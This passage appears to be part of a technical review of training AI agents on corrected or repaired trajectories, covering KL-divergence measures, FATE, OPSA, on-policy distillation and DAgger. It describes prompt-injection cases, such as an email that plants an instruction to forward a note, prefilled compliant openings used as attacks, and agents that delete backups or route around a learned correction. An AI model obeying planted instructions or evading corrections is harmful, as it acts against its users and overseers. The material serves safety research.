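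MInTRL also avoids the missing denominator. For an attempt *y* with reward *r*, it minimises

$$\Big(\lambda\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}-\big(r-\bar r\big)\Big)^2$$

where r̄ is the mean reward of eight unassisted attempts at the same problem and λ is 0.001. An attempt that does better than average should become more probable, by an amount that depends on how much better it did. The optimal policy under a KL penalty satisfies this kind of equation for every attempt, whoever wrote it, so the behavior policy does not appear. It still matters in practice. A model can't fit the equation for all attempts at once, and which attempts it fits best depends on which ones are in the data.

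One version of MInTRL again uses a substitute probability. The model may give a correction a tiny probability, and Chen, Tao and colleagues worried that π_old would then keep the model too close to its old behaviour. They replace π_old for the inserted tokens with a constant, about 0.82 per token in mathematics and 0.90 in programming, which roughly estimates the probability that the correcting model gives its own tokens. For the confirmation question, the constant 0.82 would raise the reference log-probability from −11.7 to −2.0. The loss would then push the model towards the edited attempt even if its reward were only average. The push would be slight because, with λ at 0.001, the gap of 9.7 contributes only about 0.01 inside the square, where the reward can contribute up to 1.

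Whether the constant helps seems to depend on how strong the model is. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.5 on three mathematics competitions with the constant, 29.6 with its own probabilities and 17.7 with GRPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which corrected itself using a private solution plan, scored 48.5 with the constant, 52.3 with its own probabilities and 47.3 with GRPO. Chen, Tao and colleagues suggest that the stronger model already gave the inserted tokens a reasonable probability. For each method, they report the checkpoint with the highest average on these same tests.

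They then varied the number of reviews and the length of the corrections. The model performed best when corrections made up roughly 2–4% of the tokens. With much more, it did worse than a model trained without corrections. The paper's theory multiplies the probabilities of the corrected tokens instead of averaging them, so predictable words can't offset an unlikely decision. It predicts that learning fails once the product is too small, but the experiments don't locate that limit, so a developer can't yet use the product to decide which corrections to keep.

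Results with stronger correctors are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model's replacement steps led to success in 2.87% of continuations, compared with 1.56% for the 4-billion-parameter model's own. This measures how much a correction helps during the attempt, not how well the model learns from it. Chen, Tao and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model from another developer. Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics score then rose from 29.6 to 36.8 in the version without the constant, but its programming score fell from 62.0 to 53.0 in the version with the constant, which they had not readjusted for the new corrector.

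MInTRL corrects the model only during the first 200 of its 500 updates. Over that period, the reward gap between corrected and unassisted attempts shrank towards zero, so the model increasingly succeeded without help. These results, like InT's, cover problems with checkable answers, and Chen, Tao and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work.

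## KL divergence as a predictor: RL's Razor and its retests

Perplexity gates assume that an agent learns best from text close to its own. KL divergence measures that closeness more exactly. RL's Razor links KL divergence to how much a model forgets in training, but it uses a different KL divergence from the one a developer can estimate for a set of edits.

### Which divergence a developer can compute

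As with perplexity, scoring edits with the current policy gives only the sum of KL(editor‖agent) and the editor's unknown entropy. The bound on effective sample size (ESS) uses the opposite order, KL(agent‖editor), which the developer can't compute without the editor's probabilities.

KL divergence can be small in one order and much larger in the other. Suppose a careful agent asks before deleting in 90% of runs, and its editor leaves an unconfirmed deletion in only one run in a million. A careless agent asks in one run in a million, and its editor inserts the question in only 10% of runs. The table shows a simplified case in which asking and deleting are the only outcomes and the developer knows the true probabilities.

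| | KL(editor‖agent) | KL(agent‖editor) | Long-run ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0.105 | 1.06 | 0.01% |
| Careless agent | 1.06 | 0.105 | 90% |

The careful agent's ESS is close to zero even though it has little left to learn, because the rare deletion that the editor leaves in has a weight of 100,000. The careless agent has an ESS of 90% with nearly everything still to learn. Even with exact ratios, the variance of the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent's behaviour has to change.

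The editor's entropy can also reverse the comparison. Suppose each editor words the question in any of 100 equally likely ways, and each agent does the same when it asks. Both KL divergences stay the same, but the average negative log-probability becomes 4.7 for the careful agent and 1.8 for the careless one. The careful agent looks further from its editor by this measure, although its KL(editor‖agent) is ten times smaller.

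Differences between checkpoints are more reliable, because the editor's entropy cancels when both checkpoints score the same edits. The change in average negative log-probability then estimates the change in KL(editor‖agent). The estimate requires edits that the model has not trained on, because a model can memorise particular sentences without getting closer to what the editor would write next time.

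A developer who compares two versions of the model knows both sets of probabilities, so the KL divergence between them has no unknown entropy term. *RL's Razor* is about this kind of KL divergence.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why SFT on a new task usually damages a model's older abilities more than reinforcement learning does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. Scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed as the model learned through reinforcement learning, but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

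The best predictor of this loss was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where π₀ is the model before training and π is the model afterwards. The prompts *x* all come from the new task, so a developer can compute this without data from the old ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the relationship between KL and forgetting most thoroughly on a toy task, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a 4, every even digit is correct. They pretrained a small network on this task and on pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. One set of SFT labels called every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. The two sets led to different trade-offs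 between old and new accuracy, but forgetting plotted against KL followed the same curve for both sets and for reinforcement learning. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation.

Part of that figure may come from the design, since the roughly 500 runs per method include mid-training checkpoints, and anything that grows during training will tend to correlate with forgetting. But changes in the network's weights also grow during training, and the three measures of these changes explained only 34% to 58%. In the language-model experiments, the fit with KL explained 71%.

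RL's Razor also constructs an ideal labelling, the always-correct labelling closest to the pretrained network. Suppose the network gives even digits 80% of its probability for some picture of a 4, including 20% for the digit 0. The ideal labelling drops the odd digits and divides the other probabilities by 0.8, which gives a KL(labels‖network) of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Labelling the picture 0 every time is equally correct, but its KL is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. SFT on the ideal labels preserved more of the old accuracy than reinforcement learning did. This supports the view that the choice of labels matters more than the training algorithm.

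The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the KL. Its appendix defines the ideal labelling with KL(network‖labels), which is infinite for every labelling that is always correct, because the network gives some probability to wrong digits, which have zero probability under the labels. A lemma uses KL(labels‖network), which avoids this problem. The theorem about why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model uses KL(trained‖base), whereas the forgetting result uses KL(base‖trained). The direction hardly matters on the digits, where the two orders explain 93% and 96% of the variation.

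It could matter for a safety correction. Suppose the disk agent asks in 2% of runs before training and, as before, deletes in all the others.

| Runs in which the trained agent asks | KL(base‖trained) | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 99.99% | 8.9 | 3.9 |

Because the base agent usually deletes, KL(base‖trained) depends mostly on the trained agent's probability of deleting, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Taken literally, the forgetting result predicts that the more thorough correction will damage old abilities much more. None of the experiments described here tests that prediction on a single unsafe habit.

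To find out why reinforcement learning keeps the KL small, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training rules on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from sampling from the current model rather than from learning from failures. The researchers didn't test training on a mix of the current model's samples and off-policy text, as happens when a developer adds an edited run to a GRPO group.

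This KL can be measured only after training. It predicts how much of its old abilities the model loses, but not how well it learns the new behaviour. SFT and reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy on new tasks with very different KLs, and in the digit example, labels with KLs of 0.22 and 1.61 are equally correct.

### Retests on larger tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, training Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They measured forgetting on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. Reinforcement learning again forgot much less than SFT. They also reported KL(base‖trained) for the two smallest models, where its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. It therefore explains about 27% of the variation,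 compared with 71% in *RL's Razor*.

Pooling the tasks accounts for some of the gap. The KL values range from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown but only from 0.4 to 61 on the other two tasks. Values as high as 1,255 must be totals over whole answers, so they also depend on answer length. When I calculate the correlation separately for each task from the same table, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks, though there are only six models per task.

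Much of that correlation reflects the large gap between GRPO and SFT. In four of the table's six comparisons between SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers and SFT on correct answers from the model being trained, the version with the larger KL forgot less. A developer choosing between two sets of edits for SFT also has to compare one SFT run with another, and KL did not reliably predict which run would forget less in these comparisons.

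Training on a model's own answers can also cause forgetting, even though the text starts out close to the model. Keeping only the correct answers should give a distribution similar to the ideal labels for the digits. Yet after SFT on its own MMLU answers, the smaller Llama model lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after training on the larger model's answers. Its KL from the base model was 39, compared with 4 for GRPO. This is probably because the model trained for two epochs on a fixed sample while its own distribution moved away from that sample. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had two Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each epoch, there was little or no forgetting.

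They attribute the difference between the methods to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT lowers KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for missing anything the target produces. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lowers KL(model‖target), which penalises the model for producing what the target wouldn't. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, SFT preserved old behaviour better, as one might expect. With two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first mostly unchanged, while SFT took probability away from the first. But when the new target was further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too, so its advantage may shrink for behaviour as unfamiliar to the agent as some safety edits.

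In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from documents. Context distillation trains a model to predict text without an earlier passage as well as it did with that passage in its context. They compared context distillation with several kinds of fine-tuning. For two of their models, they correlated the KL from the original model with the loss of instruction-following and mathematical ability. They measured the KL per token on the training data, which were either synthetic news or biomedical texts.

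| Model | News, instructions | News, mathematics | Biomedical, instructions | Biomedical, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six points, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. None is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation above about 0.81 in size. The negative values therefore don't refute *RL's Razor*, but they are a reason not to rely on KL when comparing a handful of training runs.

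In another experiment, more directly relevant to editing, they had each of four models rephrase the news articles before training on them, so that the text would be closer to its own writing. Accuracy on questions about the new facts rose for two models and fell for the other two. Instruction following was worse for all four than after training on the original articles, and for Qwen3-8B it dropped from 75.5 to 49.9. Rephrasing can lose or distort facts, which may explain some of the lower accuracy, but putting the text in the model's own words did not make training reliably safer or more effective.

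Fine-tuning most weakened the skills that the models had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. If an agent learned its other safety habits in post-training, fine-tuning it on edits about deletion could weaken them too.

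### Divergence from the training labels

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, measure the distance between a model and the text it is learning from with *policy-label divergence*, KL(q‖π), where q is the distribution of the training labels and π is the current model. KL(editor‖agent) is the same kind of quantity. Because the entropy of q is unknown, they treat the single reference solution to each problem as certain, which makes the divergence equal to the solution's negative log-probability under π. Setting the importance ratio's denominator to 1 likewise treats the editor's text as certain.

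They estimate the divergence on held-out problems and report how it changed during SFT of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics. They measure forgetting with ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Training step | Held-out negative log-probability | Mathematics | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 48.1% | 66.9% |
| 500 | 0.92 | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 56.5% | 52.3% |
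| 2,000 | 0.67 | 61.2% | 49.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 62.4% | 45.2% |

Khan and colleagues attribute forgetting largely to the rise in held-out divergence after step 1,000. But two thirds of the drop in ARC-Challenge score happened before then, while the divergence was still falling. The divergence is also almost the same at steps 500 and 5,000, although the ARC-Challenge scores differ by 14 points.

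The divergence doesn't track learning either. After step 1,000 it more than doubled, while math accuracy rose another 6 points. The model evidently got better at reaching correct answers as the reference wording became less likely. A disk agent could similarly learn to ask about the backups in its own words while the annotator's held-out questions became less likely.

The training method, trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS), saves ten checkpoints during an SFT run and has each one answer the training problems. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on a mixture of these answers and, a quarter of the time, the reference solution. The same Qwen model scored 65.4% on ARC-Challenge with TMS and 51.4% after SFT on its own original answers, and TMS also gave better results in mathematics. The original answers were almost certainly closer to the starting model, so initial distance would have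 ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

Khan and colleagues found that, across training methods including reinforcement learning, forgetting increased with KL from the base model. Policy-label divergence also increased with forgetting, but they compared it only among the SFT methods because reinforcement learning has no fixed labels.

### Using a divergence figure for a set of edits

Before training, the negative log-probability of each edit can help decide which edits to reread. Among edits of similar length, an unusually high value can indicate a garbled sentence, a leaked instruction or a file name that never appeared in the run. It can also indicate the decision the edit is meant to teach, so a high value is a reason to reread the edit, not to discard it. Averages are harder to compare between two annotators, because the annotators' entropies may differ.

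During SFT, the score on held-out edits shows whether the agent is getting closer to the editor's wording. A falling score is mild evidence that the agent is also learning the decision, especially if the fall comes from the tokens that start the question. But a rising score is no reason to conclude that the correction has failed, given what happened with the mathematics model.

A high KL(base‖trained) after training is a reasonable warning to retest old abilities, including safety habits unrelated to the edits. KL is most informative for comparing runs on the same task with answers of similar length. The evidence doesn't support a fixed limit for every task.

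A KL between the two models can also rule out a large change in behaviour. Khan and colleagues prove that, for any score between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of prompts changes by at most the average of

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}$$

over the same prompts. They use the bound to explain forgetting, for which it requires the KL on the old tasks' prompts. It applies equally to a correction if the score is 1 when the agent asks and 0 when it doesn't, and the prompts are the histories in which the agent used to delete.

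For two outcomes, such as asking or not asking, the smallest possible KL can be calculated exactly. If the agent goes from asking in 2% of cases to 90%, KL(trained‖base) over the whole step must be at least 0.9 ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.98), or 3.2 nats. That averages 0.016 nats per token for a 200-token step. A smaller KL means that the agent hasn't improved that much, but a larger one doesn't show that it has, because the agent may have changed in some other way. Estimating this KL requires running the trained agent from those histories, which would show directly how often it asks.

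## Safety corrections tested on the agent's own behaviour: FATE and on-policy safety distillation

The direct test of a safety correction is to run the trained agent on new tasks. FATE does this with agents that learn from repaired versions of their own unsafe runs. Two studies of chat models compare training on fixed examples with training on answers the model writes as it learns. Two studies of software agents test whether it matters which situations the corrections cover.

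### FATE: an agent repairs its own unsafe runs

Yin, Li and Wang (2026) introduce FATE in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to copy an arrival time from an email into a travel note. The email ends with a planted instruction to forward the note to an outside address. The agent prepares to send the note and never updates it. In the repaired run, it ignores the planted instruction, adds the arrival time and sends nothing.

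FATE runs the agent on a set of development tasks and scores each run for security, usefulness, needless refusal and valid tool use. Where possible, the scores come from programs that check the final state of the environment. When a run fails, the agent gets a repair prompt containing the task, the failed run and its scores. It then writes eight candidate repairs. FATE resets the environment, executes each candidate and scores it the same way.

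FATE requires each candidate repair to meet a minimum on every score except security. It then discards any candidate that another one equals or beats on all four scores and beats on at least one, and uses a combined score to choose among the rest. Because security has no minimum, an unsafe repair can pass these filters if it is the most useful one, although the tool-use score should remove many of these.

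Each training round starts with SFT on 2,048 selected repairs. A variant of GRPO follows, in which the model writes eight new repairs per prompt and the combined score is the reward. The main results use two rounds, and the second starts from new failures by the updated agent.

The repair prompt requires a whole trajectory in the original format, so the model writes the tool outputs as well as its own actions. Yin and colleagues execute the actions, but they don't specify whether the real outputs replace the ones the model wrote. If the model's outputs are kept, some repairs may train the agent on invented results, a problem similar to changing a command and keeping its output.

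### Results on held-out tasks

The tests use held-out tasks from two benchmarks that FATE also trains on. AgentDojo plants instructions in the text that tools return, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests from users. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Before | After FATE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, planted attack succeeds | 81.2% | 54.0% |
| AgentDojo, agent completes the user's task under attack | 13.2% | 39.2% |
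| AgentDojo, needless refusal | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| AgentHarm, agent complies with a harmful request | 71.9% | 12.5% |
| AgentHarm, agent refuses properly | 15.6% | 81.2% |

The trained agent had no failed run or feedback to guide it on these tasks, so the repairs did change its own behaviour. It also completed more legitimate tasks, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. But more than half of the planted attacks still succeeded. Four other model families and five other sizes of Qwen3 also improved, with attack success falling by 17 to 47 points.

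FATE reduces attack success by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% relative to the untrained model, not relative to strong baselines as the paper's abstract claims. Tool Filter, a defence that leaves the model unchanged, already lowered attack success to 55.2%, although the agent then completed only 31.2% of the users' tasks.

Yin and colleagues also had the trained model classify other agents' runs as safe or unsafe, and it was right 77.8% of the time. This tests whether the model recognises unsafe conduct, not whether it avoids it. They don't report the untrained Qwen3-8B's accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much FATE contributed.

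### Own repairs and a stronger model's repairs

An appendix to the FATE paper contains the closest published test of foreign against native corrections. In one version of the experiment, a stronger model writes the repairs instead of the agent. The table compares this version with several others, all using Qwen3-8B.

| Training data | Attack succeeds | Task completed under attack | Complies with harmful request |
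|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| The agent's failed runs, unrepaired | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| The agent's own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| The agent's own repairs, filtered, SFT only | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| A stronger model's repairs | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Full FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Full FATE beats training on the stronger model's repairs on all three measures. But Yin and colleagues don't name the stronger model or say whether its repairs went through the same filter or whether reinforcement learning followed. If the stronger-model version used SFT alone, the fair comparison is with SFT alone on the agent's own filtered repairs, and the two results are nearly identical. If it included reinforcement learning, the agent also trained on repairs it had written itself, so the comparison isn't purely between another model's text and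 the agent's own.

The gap is also small given how few tasks the test appears to have. Nearly all the AgentHarm percentages in the paper are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test tasks. The difference between 17.2% and 12.5% would then be three tasks, and each rate would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The paper describes its figures as averages over three training runs, but such averages would usually fall between multiples of 1/64. The version without rescoring also has the same four scores, to three decimal places, as a version with a quarter of the usual verifier calls. These are reasons not to rely on small differences in the paper's tables.

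Filtering made a larger difference than the source of the repairs. Harmful compliance was 11 points higher with unfiltered repairs than with filtered ones, although both came from the same model and the same kind of prompt. Harmful compliance also fell as the number of candidates per failure rose, from 34.4% with one candidate to 12.5% with eight and 11.7% with sixteen.

The agent sampled the unrepaired runs under its ordinary prompt, so they are the most on-policy text in the table. Their ESS would be at its maximum before the first update, but training on them made the agent slightly less safe.

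### Two prompts and an unused ratio

FATE is on-policy in a restricted sense. The current agent writes its own repairs, but it writes them while looking at a record of what went wrong. On a new task, it has only the task. The ratio that would correct for this difference is

$$\frac{\pi(\text{repair}\mid\text{task})}{\pi(\text{repair}\mid\text{task, failed run, feedback})}$$

A developer can compute both probabilities by scoring the repair twice with the same model. Guide uses this kind of ratio for solutions a model writes with a hint. Yin and colleagues don't use it. Their SFT stage has no ratio, and their reinforcement learning stage includes the repair prompt in both the numerator and the denominator, so its ratios start at 1.

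The missing ratios are probably smaller than the 0.00017 for the disk agent's hinted question, because a failed run with feedback is a stronger hint and a repaired trajectory is much longer. An exact correction would also have to account for the filter, whose acceptance rate for each repair depends on the other seven candidates.

FATE trains the agent to write good repairs when the prompt shows it a failure, and the agent then also behaves better under the ordinary prompt, which shows none. The training never directly raises a repair's probability under the ordinary prompt. SFT on the filtered repairs was enough to gain 24 of the 27 points on planted attacks and 55 of the 59 on harmful requests. Yin and colleagues don't compare this with SFT on the same repairs under the ordinary prompt, so it's unclear whether the repair prompt helps or limits transfer to it.

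A good part of the correction transferred even though the ratios between the two prompts were almost certainly far from 1. This suggests that high ratio variance does not by itself prevent transfer.

### OPSA and the first words of an answer

The chat studies offer a cleaner comparison between fixed examples and a model's own attempts, although they involve single answers and no tools. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, OPSA, with an earlier one, ThinkSafe. Both use the model as its own teacher by instructing it to refuse.

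In ThinkSafe, the model writes refusals with a safety instruction in its prompt. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, removes unsafe answers, and SFT trains the model on the rest with the instruction removed from the prompt. In OPSA, the model answers harmful requests without the instruction. A frozen copy of the model with the instruction then computes probabilities at every token of the answer, and training reduces the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the copy's. Harmless requests get similar treatment, with an instruction to help.

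Both methods used requests from the same set of 40,000. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three tests, and of needless refusals, averaged over two others. For a further comparison, the model was trained on answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, larger model's answers | Harmful, ThinkSafe | Harmful, OPSA | Needless refusals, ThinkSafe | Needless refusals, OPSA |
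|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 46.7 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 40.5 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 34.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 51.1 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 34.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

The larger model's answers worked much worse than the models' own refusals, and they made Qwen3-8B less safe than before. This may not be due only to using text from another model, because the content also differed. ThinkSafe's answers came from a model instructed to refuse, and they had passed Llama Guard, which is also used to judge harmful answers in these tests.

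The gap between ThinkSafe and OPSA is smaller and more informative about the training trajectories. To find out what SFT had missed, Fu and colleagues took 500 answers that the untrained Qwen3-0.6B gave to harmful requests and measured the divergence between the instructed teacher and each trained model at each token. The untrained model differed from the teacher most in the first ten tokens, especially at compliant openings such as "Sure" and "Here". ThinkSafe reduced the divergence at several of these openings but left more at formatting marks, such as the start of a title, and at variant spellings of those openings. OPSA came closer to the teacher at both.

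This measurement favours OPSA, because OPSA trains the model to reduce nearly the same divergence. The 500 answers also come from the untrained model, so the ThinkSafe model may no longer write some of the uncorrected openings on its own.

Attacks that write a compliant opening for the model and let it continue provide better evidence. Their average success rate was 14.3% with ThinkSafe and 3.6% with OPSA on R1-Distill-1.5B, and 8.2% and 0.4% on R1-Distill-8B. OPSA also had the lower rate on all three Qwen3 models. OPSA trains the model on continuations of whatever it wrote, whereas a refusal written from the start contains no example of stopping after "Sure". But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models when an attacking model kept rewording its request.

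Fu and colleagues changed both the training text and the loss. SFT gives the model one correct token at each position, while OPSA gives it the teacher's whole distribution. Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to on-policy training, but the fuller signal could account for part of it.

Their comparison of instructions is more relevant to distance. They measured how often a weak, a medium and a strong instruction turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones, then trained with each. For Qwen3-0.6B, the weak instruction made 11% of the unsafe answers safe, and the strong one 77.5%. After training with the weak instruction, 73.0% of the model's answers on the HarmBench test were harmful, compared with 5.1% after training with the strong one. The strong instruction presumably moved the teacher further from the model in training, yet its corrections transferred much better. The order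 was the same for the other two models they tried.

Needless refusals increased alongside this success, although the paper reports no such increase. In its results, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of ordinary harmless requests with the weak instruction and 23.5% with the strong one. The paper also used HarmBench requests to choose the instructions, so HarmBench isn't an independent test of that choice.

### One safe teacher, with on-policy and off-policy distillation

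A correction to a model's behaviour can disappear when the model is later trained on something else. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* with SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its original training data. They used it to teach SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size.

In the on-policy version, the student writes up to 256 tokens in response to a safety prompt, and the teacher provides its next-token probabilities at each position in that text. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the text. Both versions also include SFT on general instructions and safety examples. Shang and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that each student complied with, averaged over four benchmarks. They then trained the students for one pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems and measured again.

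| Method | Harmful compliance before GSM8K training | After GSM8K training |
|---|---|---|
| The safe teacher itself | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Ordinary safety training, no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Off-policy distillation from the safe teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| On-policy distillation from the safe teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| On-policy distillation from an ordinarily trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% |

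Before the mathematics training, the off-policy student was almost as safe as the on-policy one, so testing only at that stage would have shown little effect from the source of the text. The shared safety examples probably hide some of the difference, since they reduced harmful compliance to 2.58% without any distillation.

Mathematics training then removed much more of the off-policy student's safety than the on-policy student's. To look for a cause, Shang and colleagues examined points where the original SmolLM2 had continued a harmful prompt with a harmful word. The on-policy student assigned those words much lower probability than the off-policy student did. As in the OPSA study, training on the student's own text covered unsafe continuations that the teacher would rarely have produced.

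The lasting benefit required this particular teacher as well as on-policy text. With an ordinarily trained teacher, the on-policy student ended at 15.82%. When 20% or more of the later training examples were harmful, the distilled student was no safer than one with ordinary safety training.

The on-policy and off-policy versions also use opposite directions of KL divergence. In the OPSA experiments, switching direction while still training on the model's own text raised the overall safety score by only 0.3 points, from 88.5 to 88.8. The direction may matter less than who wrote the training text, but Fu and colleagues didn't retest those models after further training. Both conclusions about lasting safety come from experiments with only one safe teacher.

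### Which states the corrections cover

The software studies separate the situation in which a correction occurs from the text of the correction. An agent that learns only from an expert's runs sees only the situations an expert gets into. Its own small mistakes lead it into other situations, and the errors build up over a long run. Researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*. DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method from 2011, addresses it by letting the agent act and recording what the expert would have done in each situation the agent reaches.

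*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that fix bugs in real software projects. At each turn, either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher acts, and the teacher's share of the turns shrinks during training. The teacher also supplies the correct action for every turn, including those where the student acted, and the student trains on these actions with the same loss as SFT. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

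| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher alternate at random | 27.3 | 29.8 |

SFT and the alternating version both train on actions by the same teacher and give every token a weight of 1, so each one's ESS would equal its number of tokens. Yet the alternating version solved about 20 more problems with the smaller model and 30 more with the larger one. The main difference was the histories in which the teacher's actions appeared, but SFT also kept only successful runs, and the alternating version collected new runs as the student changed.

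Li and colleagues also measured KL(student‖teacher) on histories from the student's own runs. With SFT, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 per token, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. During that rise, the student was moving away from the teacher on these histories even though it was still training on the teacher's runs. With the alternating version, the KL stayed near 0.10. A developer who measured only the fit to the teacher's text could miss the rise under SFT.

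In a simpler version, the student starts a run and an expert takes over at a random turn. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, keep the runs that pass the software's tests and train only on the expert's part. On SWE-bench Verified, this gave a relative improvement over imitating complete expert runs of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. In one of their examples, the student fails for 29 turns to find a bug before the expert takes over and fixes it, a recovery that an expert working alone would seldom have had to make.

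In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a summary of the study, Lauffer reports that training on the student's own complete runs often lowered performance, even when every run had passed the tests. Some runs contained long stretches of pointless file reading, which the model then learned to repeat. The researchers had to remove runs with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file reads. The best results came from a mixture of expert corrections and complete expert runs, so keeping the training data as close as possible to the student's own behaviour wasn't the best approach.

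Lauffer also measured how far students drift from the expert during a run, using a text-embedding model to turn each partial run into a vector and comparing the student and expert vectors turn by turn. The distance grew steadily, even for students trained to imitate the expert, while two sets of expert runs stayed close together. This measure reflects the whole history, including tool outputs, which importance ratios leave out.

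Hand-edited runs have an advantage here over complete demonstrations, because when an annotator corrects the agent's first unsafe step, the agent itself reached every situation before the correction. That advantage fades as training changes the agent. After it learns not to delete the backups directly, it may start moving them to a temporary folder and emptying that folder later, which none of the old edits cover. FATE's repeated rounds and DAgger's new runs give the developer a chance to correct such behaviour.

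### Why a correction might fail to transfer

FATE is the only one of these five methods with an importance ratio in its training loss, and Yin and colleagues report neither the variance of that ratio nor the ESS. The other studies don't relate their results to either quantity. The link between large ratio variance and failed transfer is therefore an inference. It assumes that the variance reflects the distance between agent and editor, and that this distance prevents the agent from learning the correction. The experiments support at least three other explanations for a failure.

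The agent may reach a state that the corrections didn't cover. Suppose the disk agent asks about the backups when it starts from the recorded history before an edit, but not when it does the whole task itself. It has learned the correction for the recorded situation, but its own actions lead it to a different one. Editing new runs would then probably help more than making further edits to the old ones.

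It may also have learned only the specific form of the correction. A disk agent could learn to ask before using `rm` and still delete the same folder with a Python script without asking. A developer can check for this by changing the tools and the wording of the task, and by testing again after unrelated training. Shang and colleagues' off-policy student passed the initial safety tests but failed many of them after training on mathematics. Shallow safety learning would explain this, but the results don't prove it, because the students may also have differed in which unsafe continuations they had seen.

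Or the repairs may be poor. FATE's unfiltered repairs included unsafe actions, refusals of legitimate tasks and incomplete runs. A hand edit is also a poor repair if it keeps the agent's reasoning for deletion or an outdated tool result.

Each of these faults can occur whether the ratio variance is high or low. An odd or badly written edit may contain tokens to which the agent assigns very low probability, so poor repairs and high variance could appear together even if the variance didn't cause the poor repairs. The Rollout-Time Intervention results with the larger corrector are ambiguous in the same way, because its corrections differed in content as well as in likelihood.

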